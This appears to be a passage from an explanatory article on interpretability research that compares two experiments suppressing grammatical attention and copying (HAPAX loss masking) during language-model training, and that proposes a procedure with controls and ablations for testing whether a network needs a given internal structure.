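The penalised models' loss fell abruptly at around 6,000 steps, well before the steep fall in ordinary models, and for a short time they predicted words better than either of the other versions. Chen and colleagues infer that another strategy competes with grammatical attention, and that the penalty allowed it to develop sooner. They suggest that this strategy treats the surrounding words more like an unordered collection, relying less on how close they are to the missing word.

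The researchers therefore tried applying the penalty for only part of the training. Lifting it after 3,000 steps gave a final loss of 1.75, slightly but significantly better than the 1.77 from ordinary training, while the two other scores didn't differ significantly. The gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose 3,000 steps from several options for having the lowest test loss at that point. The gain was also no longer significant with longer training.

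A longer penalty had more striking effects. If the researchers lifted it well before the other strategy emerged, grammatical attention still developed, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual. The sudden rise in grammatical attention never occurred if they lifted the penalty after the strategy had emerged. Lifting it in the middle of the change, at around 6,000 steps, produced worse models on every measure than lifting it before or after.

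Chen and colleagues relate this to critical learning periods, citing Achille and colleagues (2018), who had described them in deep networks. These are stretches of training in which a network must learn certain patterns or it never will. If an altered network lacks an ability, an evaluator can't assume that ordinary training would restore it, even if nothing now prevents the network from learning it.

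A late change also leaves less time to recover, which can look like a critical period. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing every model 50,000 steps after lifting its penalty, and found the same pattern. In other cases, this control can change the conclusion. In Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's network with two routes, the timing of the damage did not affect how the routes specialised, as long as all the networks trained for the same time.

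### Masking the loss on copied text

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) used a different kind of intervention and got a different result. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, appear suddenly in ordinary training, and in-context learning improves at about the same time. Olsson and colleagues (2022) had suggested that a wide range of in-context abilities begin to develop at this point.

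Şahin and colleagues removed most of the training signal for copying. Their method, HAPAX, is named after "hapax legomenon", a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair of neighbouring tokens reappears, HAPAX leaves the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. If a story mentions "Harry Potter" twice, the model still reads both mentions, but its prediction of the second "Potter" doesn't count towards the loss. Marosi and Antal withheld a chess skill in much the same way.

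Researchers trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally and the other with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. To measure copying, they showed each model a random sequence of 25 tokens, repeated it without its last token, and asked for that token. The masked model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one. It also did worse on nearly all the tasks whose answer was in the prompt. For instance, when picking the first of three words, it scored 19.1%, while the ordinary model scored 94.9%.

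The researchers then tested 34 tasks that normally require an answer not already in the prompt. For example, the model should give "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance, so the researchers also ran a version that excluded it from the examples.

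| Tasks | Ordinary model | Masked model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Masked model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The masked model seems better at finding new answers when copying can't help, scoring 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1%. But part of this lead may come from a tendency to avoid repetition. In one task, the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. If the right answer is "negative" and the test excludes it from the examples, all five examples are labeled "positive". A model that avoids repeating that label then has an advantage even if it ignores the sentence. On this task, the masked model's score rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the answer was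 excluded, while the ordinary model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

Two other results suggest such a habit. During training, the masked model became worse at continuing ordinary text it had just seen. Six of the ten heads that were best at finding an earlier match lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The word-form tasks are better evidence, because excluding the answer hardly changed the scores. The masked model got 78.2% of past tenses and 76.6% of plurals right, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the ordinary model. Both models did better with five examples than with one on most of the 34 tasks, so they were learning something from the prompt. In-context learning can therefore develop with much less copying than usual, although many of the translation scores are too low to be much evidence about either model.

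### The random-mask control

Masking nearly a third of the tokens also gives the model less to learn from, which alone might have weakened copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model with the same number of tokens masked in each text, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model completed 93.5% of the repeated sequences, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The loss on new text was 2.70 for the random-mask model, 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the HAPAX model.

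The choice of tokens, not their number, therefore caused the early loss of copying. But the researchers stopped training the control at step 5,000 of 19,900 because of the cost, so it can't show how a random mask would have affected the final scores on the 34 tasks.

The intervention also distorted a common measure of in-context learning. This measure is a model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. It rests on the assumption that a model that learns from context should predict later tokens better. By this measure, ordinary training produced a sudden improvement, while the HAPAX models got worse. When the researchers used only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the improvement disappeared and the ordinary model no longer had an advantage. An evaluator who relied on the usual measure would have concluded that masking had destroyed in-context learning, when it had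 mainly reduced copying.

### Why the results differ

Models got worse at grammar when Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention, but in-context learning still worked when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying. This may be because the two abilities have different requirements. A model needs information from the subject of a sentence to choose the verb, but copying a token can't solve an in-context learning task whose answer isn't in the prompt.

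The interventions also differ. Chen and colleagues penalised attention between linked words, whatever the model used it for. The adjective "ugly" helps to predict "nests" partly through its meaning, so the penalty may have blocked useful information that has little to do with grammar. The overall loss did rise, from 1.77 to 2.02. One test would be to penalise attention between unrelated words that are equally far apart, adjusting λ until the overall loss rises by the same amount. If the grammar score falls just as far, the original result is weak evidence about the role of grammatical attention in particular.

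HAPAX doesn't block any computation, so some copying survived. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point in training scored above 80% for attending to the token after an earlier match. In the masked model, one head did, and it developed gradually. The abilities that remained may have needed only this weaker form of the structure.

Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that masked repetitions of similar tokens, such as a word with and without a space before it. It masked 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. The model averaged 10.9% on the 34 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. With the answer excluded, the averages were 12.8% and 15.1%. Stronger suppression did more harm, which might mean that the tasks require some copying. But the researchers point out that the stricter mask also removed much more of the other training signal.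 Masking a random 52.5% of the tokens would help to separate these explanations, as would ablating the remaining copying heads in the first masked model.

Copying heads may be hard to eliminate because they share parts with other mechanisms. An induction head needs earlier heads that record which token came before each position, and models also use that information to join pieces of words. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing such earlier heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The score is still low, but the increase suggests that some heads are biased towards matching before any training.

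The effect of suppressing a strategy is also harder to interpret when strategies share parts. Şahin and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues (2025) on "strategy coopetition", in which competing strategies can reuse the same induction heads during training. Suppressing one strategy may then help the other by removing competition, or harm it by removing a part that both need. If an ability fails to develop, the evaluator must still determine whether it depended on the suppressed strategy or only on a part the two strategies shared.

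Chance may also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues used three seeds per version, while Şahin and colleagues based their main results on one seed. Their margins of error describe variation between test questions, not between training runs. Two further runs on different hardware and a larger pair of models showed similar trends. Results can differ considerably even between experiments with nearly the same design. Removing 80% of the connections before training left Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's networks with about 90% accuracy on regular verbs, but McClelland and Lupyan got 75% with the same architecture and verbs.

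### A procedure for altered training

An evaluator who wants to know whether a network needs a certain structure could proceed as follows:

1. Train ordinary networks from several random seeds, and record when the structure and the ability appear.
2. Alter the training to suppress the structure, preferably in more than one way. A penalty and a masked loss have different side effects.
3. Measure how much of the structure is left, using a test that doesn't depend on the ability itself.
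4. Train control networks on the same data for the same number of steps, with a penalty or mask of the same size aimed at random targets.
5. Test every network at frequent checkpoints. A final score can't distinguish an ability that developed late from one that developed on time.
6. Ablate what is left of the structure in each finished network, and ablate random components for comparison.

The last step is needed because a network can learn an ability without the full usual structure and still rely on the part that remains. The invented figures below are for a model that normally uses ten attention heads to make verbs agree with their subjects. In the altered networks, the evaluator ablates any heads that still do this.

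| Network | Strength of the structure | Grammar score | Score after ablating those heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 90% | 62% |
| Random penalty | 0.58 | 89% | 62% |
| Targeted penalty, first possible result | 0.10 | 88% | 87% |
| Targeted penalty, second possible result | 0.10 | 88% | 61% |
| Targeted penalty, third possible result | 0.10 | 60% | 59% |

An 88% score that barely changes after the ablation suggests that a substitute has formed, and the evaluator can look for it among the other components. If the score falls to 61%, the network still relies on the few remaining heads, and the penalty was too weak to show whether it could do without them. A score of 60% before any ablation suggests that the network couldn't learn the ability under the penalty. The random penalty makes general disruption a less likely cause, but the targeted penalty may still have blocked something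 other than the structure.

Şahin and colleagues carried out part of this last step. They report that function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate, still developed in the masked model and contributed to its answers. Earlier studies had found that these heads matter more than induction heads for in-context learning in ordinary models. The masked model therefore seems to have developed at least part of the usual mechanism rather than a new one.

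The random ablations matter because altered training, like pruning, can leave a network more fragile. In Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's second simulation, researchers removed half of a route's connections after training. Networks with early damage to one or both routes lost more accuracy than undamaged ones, even if they had learned the verbs reasonably well. Ablation can also mislead because, as Chen and colleagues note, a structure may form early in training and become unimportant, like a human tailbone, yet be so entangled with other computations that removing it still does harm. Ablating the structure at several checkpoints can help show whether the network depended on it more while learning the ability than at the end of training.
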